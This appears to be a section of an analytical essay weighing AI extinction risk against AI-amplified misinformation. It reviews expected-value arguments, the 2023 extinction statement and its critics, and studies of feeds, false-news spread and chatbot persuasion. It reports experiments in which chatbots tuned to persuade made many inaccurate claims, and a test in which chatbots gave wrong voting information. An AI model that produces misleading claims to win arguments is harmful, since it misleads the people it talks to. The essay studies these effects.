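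The philosopher David Thorstad makes a less obvious objection, summarized on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics. If the danger is very high and stays high, preventing a catastrophe now is worth less, because another will probably follow soon. If the risk is 20% in every century, humanity can expect to survive four more centuries on average. Removing this century's risk entirely raises the average to five, a gain of one century. Even if each century is better than the last by a steady amount, the gain is only five times the value of the first.

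The result changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1,000 centuries, counting this one, so removing the 20% risk adds an expected 200 centuries. Anyone who argues from the distant future that AI extinction matters far more than every other problem therefore needs a reason to think humanity will be much safer after this century.

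A simpler calculation counts only people alive today. The expected number of deaths is 8.2 billion multiplied by the chance that AI kills everyone.

| Chance that AI kills everyone | Expected deaths among people now alive |
|---|---|
| 10% | 820 million |
| 0.1% | 8.2 million |
| 0.0073% | 600,000 |
| 0.001% | 82,000 |

Suppose that amplified vaccine rumors were certain to kill 600,000 people over the same period. This figure is hypothetical, but malaria kills about that many people a year. If the chance of extinction is 0.1%, extinction accounts for nearly 14 times as many expected deaths as the rumors, but if the chance is 0.001%, the rumors account for about seven times as many as extinction. The expected deaths are equal when the chance of extinction is roughly 1 in 14,000.

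We can't tell which side of that line the chance of extinction falls on without relying heavily on judgment. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% is more than a thousand times higher than the line, which would rank extinction above the rumors. A skeptic like Gary Marcus might put the chance below the line. They agree about how severe extinction would be, so its severity can't settle their disagreement over the ranking.

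A government also has to consider how much its money would reduce each danger. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.1% and a research program would cut it by one hundredth. That would save 82,000 lives in expectation. If spending the same money on answering vaccine rumors would prevent a fifth of the 600,000 deaths, it would save 120,000. The government should then spend the money on the smaller danger, at least if it counts only people now alive.

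### Making a fear sayable and getting rivals to cooperate

The Center for AI Safety, which organized the May 2023 statement, said little about ranking harms. On the signing page, it explained that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it wanted to "open up discussion". It also wanted to create common knowledge. A belief is common knowledge when everyone knows that others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. A researcher who privately feared extinction might keep quiet to avoid looking like a crank, but speaking up was less risky once hundreds of colleagues had signed.

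Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had shared their fears only in private (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). He kept it to 22 words so that people who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could sign. He thought a list of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. He was talking about remedies, but a long list of harms would have caused a similar problem, since some people who fear superintelligence think the danger from misinformation is exaggerated.

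The fear did become easier to express. The Center for AI Safety noted in its newsletter that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months earlier. Now Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had shared the statement and said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". The center also cited a new US research plan that called for work on existential risk, but that plan came out a week before the statement, so opinion in Washington was already changing.

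Hendrycks also hoped that a shared danger would make rival countries cooperate. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, he compared the moment to the period before the atomic bomb, when nuclear scientists were discussing what they might be about to create. He said the world had since cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should put the same effort into AI. In Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, he blamed part of the danger on an AI arms race and said everyone was "in the same boat".

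The center's newsletter illustrates the idea with an image from an article by the AI researcher Katja Grace. A crowd stands on a frozen lake with treasure on the far shore. If the ice is thin, even a selfish person has a reason not to run. Suppose a government values winning the AI race at 10 points and its people's survival at 1,000. If racing adds half a percentage point to the chance of extinction, the expected loss is 5 points, so the government races. If racing adds two percentage points, the expected loss is 20 points, and holding back is better. But a government that expects its rival to race anyway may not gain much safety by holding back, which is one reason for warning everyone publicly and at the same time.

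When critics complained about the harms the statement left out, Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once: "it's not 'either/or' but 'yes/and'" (Fung, 2023, *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of 'extinction' risk*). He said it would be reckless either to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, likewise urged people to talk about both present harms and doomsday risks.

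The Center for AI Safety backed this up to some extent. Its newsletter listed misinformation and bias among the risks that governments must address. It also supported a proposal from the AI Now Institute, one of the groups most critical of the industry, to make developers legally liable for harm their systems cause. That liability could cover both copyright infringement and chemical weapons. In its overview of AI risks, the center warns that personalized influence campaigns "may destabilize our shared sense of reality". So the organizers did consider misinformation a serious risk. Researchers have separately tested whether the public can pay attention to both current harms and extinction risk as easily as "yes/and" implies.

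### Recognizing victims

"Yes/and" is a good answer to someone who worries that money for one problem will come out of another's budget, but it is less satisfying to someone who objects to what the statement implies. More than 350 prominent people compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war because of what it might do, without mentioning anything it had already done. Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested after a false face-recognition match, might reasonably conclude that they considered her arrest minor. On this view, calling a harm catastrophic publicly acknowledges how grave it is, so leaving out present harms implies that they matter less. Critics make the same complaint when researchers reserve the word "safety" for preventing extinction, because a wrongful arrest also threatens a person's safety.

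The two camps often have different victims in mind. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about superintelligence, with one from the institute that Timnit Gebru founded. In the first, the potential victims are all of humanity, and the proposed remedy is an international effort to halt or strictly regulate AI. The second focuses on marginalized communities, who would help design technology and could refuse systems that harm them. Oldenburg and Papyshev read only one text from each camp, so they can't show how common these views are. But the contrast helps explain why people focused on present harms think the other camp ignores those being hurt now, while people worried about extinction think their critics ignore a risk to everyone.

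Ranking one harm below another isn't necessarily an insult. A nurse who sends a heart attack patient in ahead of someone with a broken leg doesn't think less of the second patient, who accepts the wait because a doctor will eventually treat the leg. But if the waiting room kept filling with people who might have a heart attack next year, and nobody ever looked at the leg, that patient would start to doubt assurances of equal respect. The complaint about recognition is therefore much stronger if governments neglect present harms than if they act on them under some other name.

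People can also recognize a harm without calling it existential. Woodruff would probably benefit more from an apology, compensation and a rule against arresting people on a face match alone than from hearing that her arrest was existential.

### Serving power

Many critics think extinction framing mainly helps the companies that build AI. On the day of the statement, the linguist Emily Bender compared its signatories to the villains in *Scooby-Doo*, a cartoon in which the monster is usually a man in a mask with something to gain. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted her as saying that when "the AI bros scream ‘Look a monster!’", people should pull off the mask and see the data theft, wasted energy and polluted information underneath. Goudarzi asked why anyone would keep improving a technology they feared so much.

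The historian David Brock uses the term "wishful worries" for problems that it would be nice to have, compared with the painful ones people actually face. A company that warns about its product becoming too intelligent is also telling investors that the product is extremely powerful, but it gets no such advantage from warning that the product gives wrong answers about vaccines.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) develops this into a theory. Ordinary hype doesn't last long, because customers find out whether the product works. "Deep hype" is about a transformation too vague and distant for anyone to check, so money and attention keep coming. Talk of saving humanity then makes extreme risk-taking look like a duty and the companies look like the right ones to be in charge. The paper interprets what industry leaders say and doesn't measure whether warnings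 bring in investment. It also treats human-level AI as technically doubtful, which looked more reasonable in 2025 than it does after the past year's advances.

There is some evidence for a selfish motive. Roose reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had spoken in the US Senate that same month in favor of regulation and supported government licenses for makers of the most advanced models. Licenses tend to favor companies that already have the lawyers and money to get them. When California legislators proposed binding safety rules for large models in 2024, OpenAI opposed the bill, which invites suspicion about its support for regulation in general. Hendrycks had a tie to the industry too, since Elon Musk's company xAI made him its safety adviser later in 2023, according to TIME.

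But Altman had also written on his blog in February 2015, before OpenAI existed and before he had a chatbot to sell, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If fear of extinction were good marketing, more of the industry would probably use it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for training AI, has said he doesn't worry about the technology at all. Mark Zuckerberg has played down the danger for years, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, did not sign the statement.

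Many people who did sign were not selling AI products. They included Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, the climate scientist Alan Robock, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and, by Brauner and Chan's count, more than 100 AI professors. Some of the professors may have had grants or company shares, but it is hard to see how Kane would benefit from OpenAI raising money. Even the skeptical open letter *Existential Risk?* acknowledged that scientists its author respected had signed.

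These names are good evidence against a plot. But the framing could still affect who holds power, because sincere people can help a company without meaning to. A disarmament expert's signature makes Altman's next to it more credible. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan avoid the question of motive and argue that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it. That would be a reason to watch the AI companies closely even if every executive were honest.

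Fear also doesn't reliably produce the rules that companies want. Anthropic had warned about AI more than most companies, yet in 2026 the US government issued an order against its two most capable models.

### What a wider category would gain and lose

The psychologist Nick Haslam coined the term "concept creep" for the way words about harm come to cover more things. He found that they spread horizontally, to new kinds of harm, and vertically, to milder ones. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* explains this with his example of bullying. In the 1970s the word meant children deliberately and repeatedly hurting someone with less power. It has since spread horizontally to shunning, online abuse and adults' behavior at work, and vertically to acts that are unintentional or happen only once.

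"Existential risk" can spread in both directions too. Bostrom's definition already covers permanent dystopia as well as extinction, and Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini would extend the term to the death of one person. Haslam studied psychological terms, so this is only an analogy, but it helps show that a wider meaning isn't automatically a mistake. As *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* explains, some people see the growing concern with harm as moral progress and others as oversensitivity. The wider meaning of "bullying" helps an office worker whose colleagues shun her, but it may make it harder for a teacher to find the most dangerous cases in a school.

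Calling misinformation an extinction-level risk does very little to help set priorities. If false stories kill 600,000 people, those deaths already count. If the stories also raise the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, a planner can add 82,000 expected deaths without changing any definitions. The wider label would make it harder to see which disasters would leave people able to try again. But a narrow label has a drawback too, because once officials have a separate category for extinction, they may put a one-in-a-million danger in it and stop asking how likely it is.

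Widening the definition of extinction-level risk to include present harms could help build a political coalition within a country. A Noema essay written after the 2023 statement argued that focusing on surveillance, disinformation and other present concerns could unite more groups and also reduce long-term existential risk. A parent angry about a social media feed and a researcher afraid of superintelligence might both support a law that makes companies liable for damage.

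Widening the definition of extinction-level risk to include harms such as misinformation would probably do more harm than good in international agreements. Every government loses if everyone dies, but some gain when false stories spread among a rival's voters. Governments also disagree about what is false. The Center for AI Safety warns that authoritarian governments could use "fact-checking" AI to censor people, and such governments might welcome a treaty against misinformation. An agreement limited to preventing human extinction would give them less opportunity to justify censorship.

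People who want victims recognized have the most to gain from widening the category of extinction-level risk, because they are asking for public acknowledgment. But a term that covers a wrongful arrest, a genocide and the end of humanity no longer expresses what is particular about any of them, so widening it weakens the acknowledgment. Survivors of a genocide, for example, might feel that sharing the term with a wrongful arrest makes their own loss sound smaller.

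Counting present harms as extinction-level risks appeals to critics of corporate power mainly because identifiable companies are already causing those harms. If amplified misinformation counted as catastrophic, Meta would have to answer for its feeds today, whereas a warning about superintelligence doesn't require it to do anything. But companies can also use a broad category to their advantage. An executive could announce a campaign against existential risks, put warning labels on a few deepfakes and keep building more powerful models. Critics who want to hold a company accountable would do better to name the harm and the person who approved the product.

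Some of these conflicts disappear if people use different words for different jobs. In Plunkett and Sundell's example, a botanist and a chef disagree about whether a tomato is a fruit. The botanist's definition is better in a biology class but would be a nuisance in a kitchen. Similarly, a government could use a narrow definition of extinction risk in a treaty and a broad definition of serious harm in its liability law. This wouldn't satisfy everyone, because the treaty might still get most of the press coverage and money.

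### Which disagreements are about facts

Even if people agreed on definitions, a large factual dispute would remain. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied disagreements about existential risk from AI, using hundreds of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, a popular program about technology. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI into separate premises, then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for where each pair diverged. They separated the underlying disagreements from those that followed from other disagreements.

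| What the underlying disagreement was about | Share |
|---|---|
| Causes and effects | 40% |
| Forecasts | 26% |
| Current facts | 19% |
| Values | 11% |
| Definitions | About 4% |

In one pair, LeCun argued that engineers could keep AI safe by improving it gradually, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that nobody could control a superintelligence forever. Both considered extinction unacceptable, but they disagreed about how quickly AI would advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

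The result has limited relevance to misinformation. Koçak and colleagues compared people who think AI might destroy humanity with people who doubt it, but didn't compare either group with critics like Whittaker, who object to how the others use "existential". Definitions are also easy to miss in conversation. Speakers left about 40% of them unstated, so the researchers had to infer them. Values and definitions seemed to play a bigger part in the podcast's debate over AI companions, since guests disagreed about what counts as a real relationship, though the sample was too small to be sure. The argument over whether misinformation is an extinction-level risk probably resembles both the debate over AI companions and the one over whether AI might destroy humanity.

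Still, each of the four purposes depends on facts that a definition can't settle. How much priority extinction deserves depends on how likely it is. Warnings can bring rival governments together only if those governments believe them and expect one another to hold back. The complaint about victims is stronger if extinction talk draws help away from them, and the complaint about power is stronger if the resulting laws protect big companies. For misinformation, these arguments also depend on how many people false stories persuade.

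## What experiments show about feeds, false stories and AI persuasion

For a false story to do harm, people have to see it, believe it and act on it. Researchers understand fairly well how false stories spread, and less well how feeds and chatbots change opinions. They know very little about what people do as a result.

### The "six times faster" claim

Grimes told the Effective Altruism Forum that disinformation spreads six times faster than the truth. The figure comes from *The spread of true and false news online* by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018). They traced about 126,000 cascades (an original tweet and all its retweets) on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. Six fact-checking organizations had investigated the stories and judged them true, false or mixed. True stories took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people.

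True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. The figure therefore compares unusually successful stories, not average rumors. "True" also has a narrow meaning here, because fact-checkers investigate doubtful claims and ignore most ordinary news. Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check another 13,240 cascades that the fact-checkers hadn't covered, and the results were nearly identical, but those were rumors too. The study therefore doesn't show that a vaccine rumor spreads further than a routine newspaper report about the same vaccine.

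Vosoughi and colleagues found that a false story was 70% more likely to be retweeted than a true one, even after they controlled for the original poster's follower count and activity. Bots sped up true and false stories about equally, so human choices explain the gap. The researchers suspect that people share falsehoods because they are novel. The false stories differed more than the true ones from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust.

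A 70% advantage at each step can produce a much larger gap in reach. Suppose each person who posts a true story prompts, on average, 0.5 other people to pass it on. The expected number of posters is then 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which totals 2. If each person who posts a false story prompts 0.85 others, the total is 1 / (1 − 0.85), or about 6.7. More than three times as many people post the false story, even though the two stories differ only in how many people each poster prompts.

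Juul and Ugander (2021), in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, found that this probably accounts for most of the difference. Vosoughi and colleagues had also reported that false stories travel through longer chains of people and spread more widely at each step. But a big cascade tends to be long and wide whatever it is about, and when Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of the same size, the differences in shape disappeared. In Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?*, Ugander says that flagging stories after many people have passed them on would slow true and false ones equally. He says platforms would do better to make each person less likely to pass on a falsehood, for instance by asking people to consider a story's accuracy before they share it.

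Another reason to distrust claims about long chains is that Twitter's data link every retweet to the original poster, even when a user saw the story through somebody else, so researchers have to guess who got it from whom. The 2018 study used a method that assumes people retweet only accounts they follow. In *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the same cascades under other assumptions. For cascades of about 100 people or more, the old and new versions shared less than a fifth of their links. The claim that the truth took 20 times as long to get ten steps from its source depends on such guesses, but the "six times" figure doesn't, because you can count the people who posted a story without knowing whom they copied.

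The figure has less to do with AI than people who quote it often assume. Twitter made its algorithmic feed the default only in 2016, near the end of the period, and Vosoughi and colleagues didn't separate the effect of ranking from that of people's own choices. They also counted retweets, which don't measure how many readers believed the stories, since some people retweet a rumor to make fun of it.

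### What ranking amplifies

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured amplification for 806 Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. Over two weeks in February 2023, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm chose for each user, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

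The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger than those in the newest-first list, by 0.47 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average tweet it picked was angrier than about 68% of the tweets in that list. Its picks were also more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations, and readers felt worse about those opponents afterward. Users rated the political tweets it picked as less worth seeing than the political tweets in the newest-first list.

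This is good evidence that ranking by engagement favors posts that provoke people. But Milli and colleagues measured anger and hostility, and an angry post can be accurate. The largest experiment on misinformation itself suggests that ranking has the opposite effect there, though other researchers dispute what the result means.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Academics ran a set of experiments with Meta around the 2020 US election. Nearly 200,000 people took part in total, according to Stanford GSB's *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization*. In the most relevant experiment, reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a group of consenting users to a newest-first feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the normal algorithm.

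People with the newest-first feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more content from moderate friends. The newest-first feed had no significant effect on what people knew about politics, how extreme their views were or how much they disliked the other party. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that companion experiments, which removed reshared posts or showed people less from sources that shared their politics, didn't change attitudes either.

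The algorithm may have seemed to protect people from misinformation in this experiment because Meta made emergency changes to it while the experiment was running, from September 24 to December 23, 2020. The changes were meant to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud on Facebook. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) showed that they reduced the misinformation reaching users who kept the normal algorithm, so the comparison group had an unusually clean feed. Meta made 63 such "break-glass" changes to the feed in 2020, and the public still doesn't know when most of them applied or what they did, according to *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* in Tech Policy Press.

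Przemyslaw Grabowicz, one of the critics, told Courthouse News that the paper makes the standard Facebook algorithm look good at stopping misinformation, "which is questionable". He and his colleagues also pointed out that researchers have to register such experiments in advance, so a company could learn what they were looking for and improve its algorithm during the study. The critics raise this only as a possibility, and the 2020 election gave Meta another obvious reason to act.

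The criticism seriously weakens the finding about untrustworthy sources, but it weakens the finding about attitudes less. Users with the newest-first feed saw more untrustworthy content for three months of a bitter election, and their opinions still didn't measurably change. It is still uncertain whether an ordinary algorithm in an ordinary year would have had an effect.

### Two experiments on X

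Researchers have since found ways to experiment on feeds without a company's help. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote a browser extension that rearranged people's X feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for political violence or opposition to working with the other party, and classed posts with at least four as hostile. For seven days in the summer of 2024, the extension moved hostile posts far down some users' feeds and added extra ones to other users' feeds. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

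Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). After a week, those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each shift with about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility, which means that the long-term rise is less than a degree a year.

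*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Science, 2025) is the best evidence so far that the order of posts in a feed can change how people feel about their political opponents, but its estimates are imprecise. The true effect of removing hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The extension cut one group's exposure to these posts by 91% and raised the other's by only 23%, yet the two groups' feelings shifted by about the same amount, which is odd. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change lasted.

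In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Nature, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 active American users to stay on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the researchers could test the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

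Switching the algorithm on made people 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on an index of views about policy and the news, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Their party loyalties and dislike of the other party didn't change. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these attitudes.

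Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists whose posts it had shown them. Afterward, even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turn the algorithm off therefore keep seeing posts from accounts it led them to follow. This is a mild case of Russell's worry about algorithms that change their users, although nothing suggests that X's algorithm was planning ahead.

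The result may also explain the findings of the Meta experiment, whose participants had already been using the algorithm. The effects of that use may have lasted through the three months without the algorithm, so the experiment could have found no effect even if the original exposure had a large one.

Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed differ from everyone else in ways that make them react more strongly. Gauthier and colleagues could adjust for age and education but not for personality. The shift also seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unchanged. Becoming more conservative also doesn't mean someone has been misinformed. But the algorithm did show 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists, which doesn't make rumors easier to check.

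### Chatbots that argue

Chatbots may influence people more than feeds do, partly because they can answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how persuasive chatbots are. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted about nine minutes on average.

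An average persuasive conversation moved people 9.4 points compared with a control group. Many people moved a little without changing sides, since someone who went from 30 to 39 still disagreed. The effect is several times larger than the shifts in the feed experiments, as far as such different scales can be compared. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

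People often fear that AI will persuade by learning a person's weaknesses. In these experiments, giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point. Telling it to give plenty of facts and evidence worked much better, and beat storytelling and appeals to moral values. Unfortunately, the facts got worse as their number grew. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 78% of the time under other instructions but only 62% of the time when told to concentrate on information. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, training and instructions:

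| | Average setup | Most persuasive setup |
|---|---|---|
| Shift among all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among those who first disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average setup and between six and seven in the most persuasive one. So a company or campaign that trained a chatbot only to win arguments would probably produce a lot of misinformation unintentionally, much like a feed that promotes falsehoods because they get comments.

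The models didn't seem to persuade people by lying, though. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered, and false claims worked no better than true ones. So it may be possible to build a chatbot that is both persuasive and honest, but nobody has to build one that way. The researchers also used a scoring system to pick the most persuasive replies from a small model that anyone can download. This raised the model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching a leading commercial model of the previous summer.

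Opinions about candidates seem harder to change than opinions about policies. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), chatbots argued for candidates in three countries. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points toward her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters about 10 points. The US shift was presumably smaller because Americans had already heard most of the arguments about Trump.

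All of these people were taking part in a study, and the British ones were paid. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a machine about a topic like housing policy. A campaign chatbot that can move people 10 points would have little effect if they closed the window after the first message. This doubt applies less to chatbots that people already use every day, which might give a political answer while helping someone plan a trip. The models have also improved since then. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared them with skilled human persuaders and found that the models were more persuasive.

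### AI in real elections

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found that half of the known deepfakes they studied from that year's elections involved no intent to deceive. Some politicians, for example, had used AI to translate their speeches. Most of the deceptive deepfakes would have been cheap to make without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms around that year's major elections. Meta has an interest in reporting a low number, and fact-checkers can only rate what they notice. Still, no researcher has shown that a deepfake decided a national election in 2024.

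These findings predate today's video generators and chatbots, which are far better than those of 2024 and have many more users. The danger may also have shifted from fakes spread on purpose to ordinary chatbot answers that happen to be wrong. In November 2026 NPR reported, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, on a test of seven chatbots for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its developer interface, but the non-profit says it got similar results on the ordinary website.

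A voter who trusts a wrong registration deadline can lose their vote without changing their mind about anything. But the test counted wrong answers, and it is unknown how many people missed an election because of one.

### The case that the alarm is overstated

Ceren Budak, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues argued in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that the public and many journalists have an exaggerated picture of the problem. Most people see little false or inflammatory content. Exposure is concentrated in a small fringe of users who already hold strong views and often go looking for it. During the 2016 US election, for instance, Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of the Twitter users they studied accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources. Huge totals, such as millions of views for a false story, sound alarming only because people forget how many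 billions of views everything else gets. (Nyhan and another of the article's writers, Emily Thorson, had also worked on the Meta experiments.)

Budak and colleagues also doubt that algorithms are mainly responsible, and later research on YouTube supports them. Milli and colleagues recount that several studies found viewers often reach extremist videos through subscriptions and links on other sites, although many people once thought YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step. This weakens Tristan Harris's story about feeds that turn a new mother into a flat-earther, though YouTube had changed its recommendations before some of these studies took place.

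Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier applied similar reasoning to chatbots and image generators in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023). They argued that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce, but there was already more than anyone could read, and demand limits its reach. AI can also make fakes more realistic, but a crude fake or a real photograph with a false caption already works on people who want to believe it. They saw little evidence that tailoring messages to individuals makes the messages much more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues' results support them on this. The skeptics' case looks weaker for conversation, since a chatbot that argues back was clearly more persuasive than a written message.

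Low average exposure is reassuring only if harm depends on the average. A rumor that persuades 1% of a city's people to attack their neighbors does harm even if the other 99% never see it. Budak and colleagues accept this and want platforms to answer for what happens among the most exposed users. They also call for more research outside the United States and Western Europe, in countries where companies put less effort into moderation.

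The size of the problem also depends on what counts as misinformation. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, combined survey experiments with data on what American users saw in early 2021. They estimated that stories fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered people's intention to get a Covid vaccine by only 0.05 percentage points per user. Unflagged stories that made vaccines look dangerous lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. A typical one, from a mainstream outlet, accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after vaccination, but left many readers with a false idea of the risk.

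If misinformation means only outright falsehoods, the skeptics are right that it did little harm in the case of vaccines. The definition used here also includes misleading content, which makes the harm much larger. The estimate takes what people in surveys said they intended to do and scales it up to a huge population, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the 46-fold gap seems unlikely to be an accident of the method.

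### Effects that reach everyone at once

Critics of the reassuring studies also object to the experiments' design. Nearly all of the experiments measure how changing one person's feed affects that person, while leaving the rest of society alone. They can't measure how feeds affect society as a whole, including people who never open the app.

Suppose dislike of the other party, scored from 0 to 100, would average 40 in a country without ranked feeds. Ranked feeds add 1 point to each user's score through the posts that person sees. They add another 9 points to everyone's score because politicians and journalists learn that angry messages get attention and write more of them. A researcher now gives a few thousand people a newest-first feed.

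| | Baseline | Effect on everyone | Effect of own feed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users with the ranked feed | 40 | 9 | 1 | 50 |
| Users moved to a newest-first feed | 40 | 9 | 0 | 49 |
| A country with no ranked feeds | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The researcher compares 50 with 49 and concludes that ranked feeds add 1 point of anger, when they actually add 10. The other 9 points come from living in a country that the feeds have made angrier, which affects both groups equally and so cancels out of the comparison. Recruiting a million participants would only measure the 1 point more precisely.

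The vaccine rumor works the same way. If it pushes vaccination below the level needed to prevent measles outbreaks, everyone without immunity is at risk, including babies too young for the vaccine whose parents never saw the rumor. If an experiment hid the rumor from 1,000 parents, their babies would catch measles about as often as other babies.

Economists call such changes general equilibrium effects. Milli and colleagues point out that the Meta experiment couldn't capture them, and give the example of an algorithm that promotes a certain kind of post, which leads people to write more of it. Their own study has the same limit. By 2023 even the newest-first list contained tweets from people who had spent years learning what the algorithm promoted, so comparing the two lists may understate the algorithm's effect.

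Slow effects are also easy to miss. If feeds raised hostility by a tenth of a point a month, the change over a three-month study would be 0.3 points, which is too small to detect in most samples. Over a decade, the same trend would add 12 points.

The argument is sound, but it shows only that large effects could exist without appearing in these experiments. Claiming that they do exist requires other evidence. Effects on a whole society can also be smaller than effects on individuals. If two parties both deploy persuasive chatbots, each may win 3% of the other's voters, leaving the election result unchanged.

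Comparing whole communities or countries is the natural test, but there are few of them and they differ in many other ways. In *Cross-country trends in affective polarization*, Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro compared twelve rich democracies over four decades. Dislike of opposing parties rose fastest in the United States and fell in about half of the countries, even though people were going online in all of them. So social media probably doesn't polarize every society it reaches. It might still polarize countries with two hostile parties and partisan television, which a comparison of twelve countries can't settle.

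Having people stop using a platform removes more of its influence than changing their feed does. Gauthier and colleagues note that Americans who left Facebook for such an experiment in 2018 became less polarized. But their friends stayed on Facebook, so this design also misses any effect the platform has on everyone.

### How severe and how reversible

The measured effects are mostly small, such as two degrees of warmth or about five places in a hundred on a scale from left to right. Small effects matter when something is near a tipping point. In the measles example, a rumor that put three parents in a hundred off vaccinating was enough to turn a few cases into an epidemic, and Allen, Watts and Rand's estimate of 2.28 points is not far below that. An effect of this size could also change the result of an election that would otherwise be decided by half a percentage point. But it can't push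 a society over a distant threshold, and civilization would break down only if a great many things were near their limits at the same time.

The earlier pandemic calculation assumed that misinformation raises the chance of a failed response by ten percentage points. No experiment has tested anything like that. The vaccine estimate makes it plausible that misleading stories would cause deaths in a pandemic, but it takes many more assumptions to get from fewer vaccinations to a response so bad that civilization ends. The ten-point figure depends on society-wide effects that experiments miss.

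Much of the damage fades or can be reduced, which weakens the case for permanent decline. More than half of a chatbot's persuasive effect disappeared within a month. Hiding hostile posts on X made people less angry while they scrolled, but the researchers found no difference in their emotions after the study. Meta's emergency measures reduced misinformation within weeks, so the company could limit the problem when it chose to.

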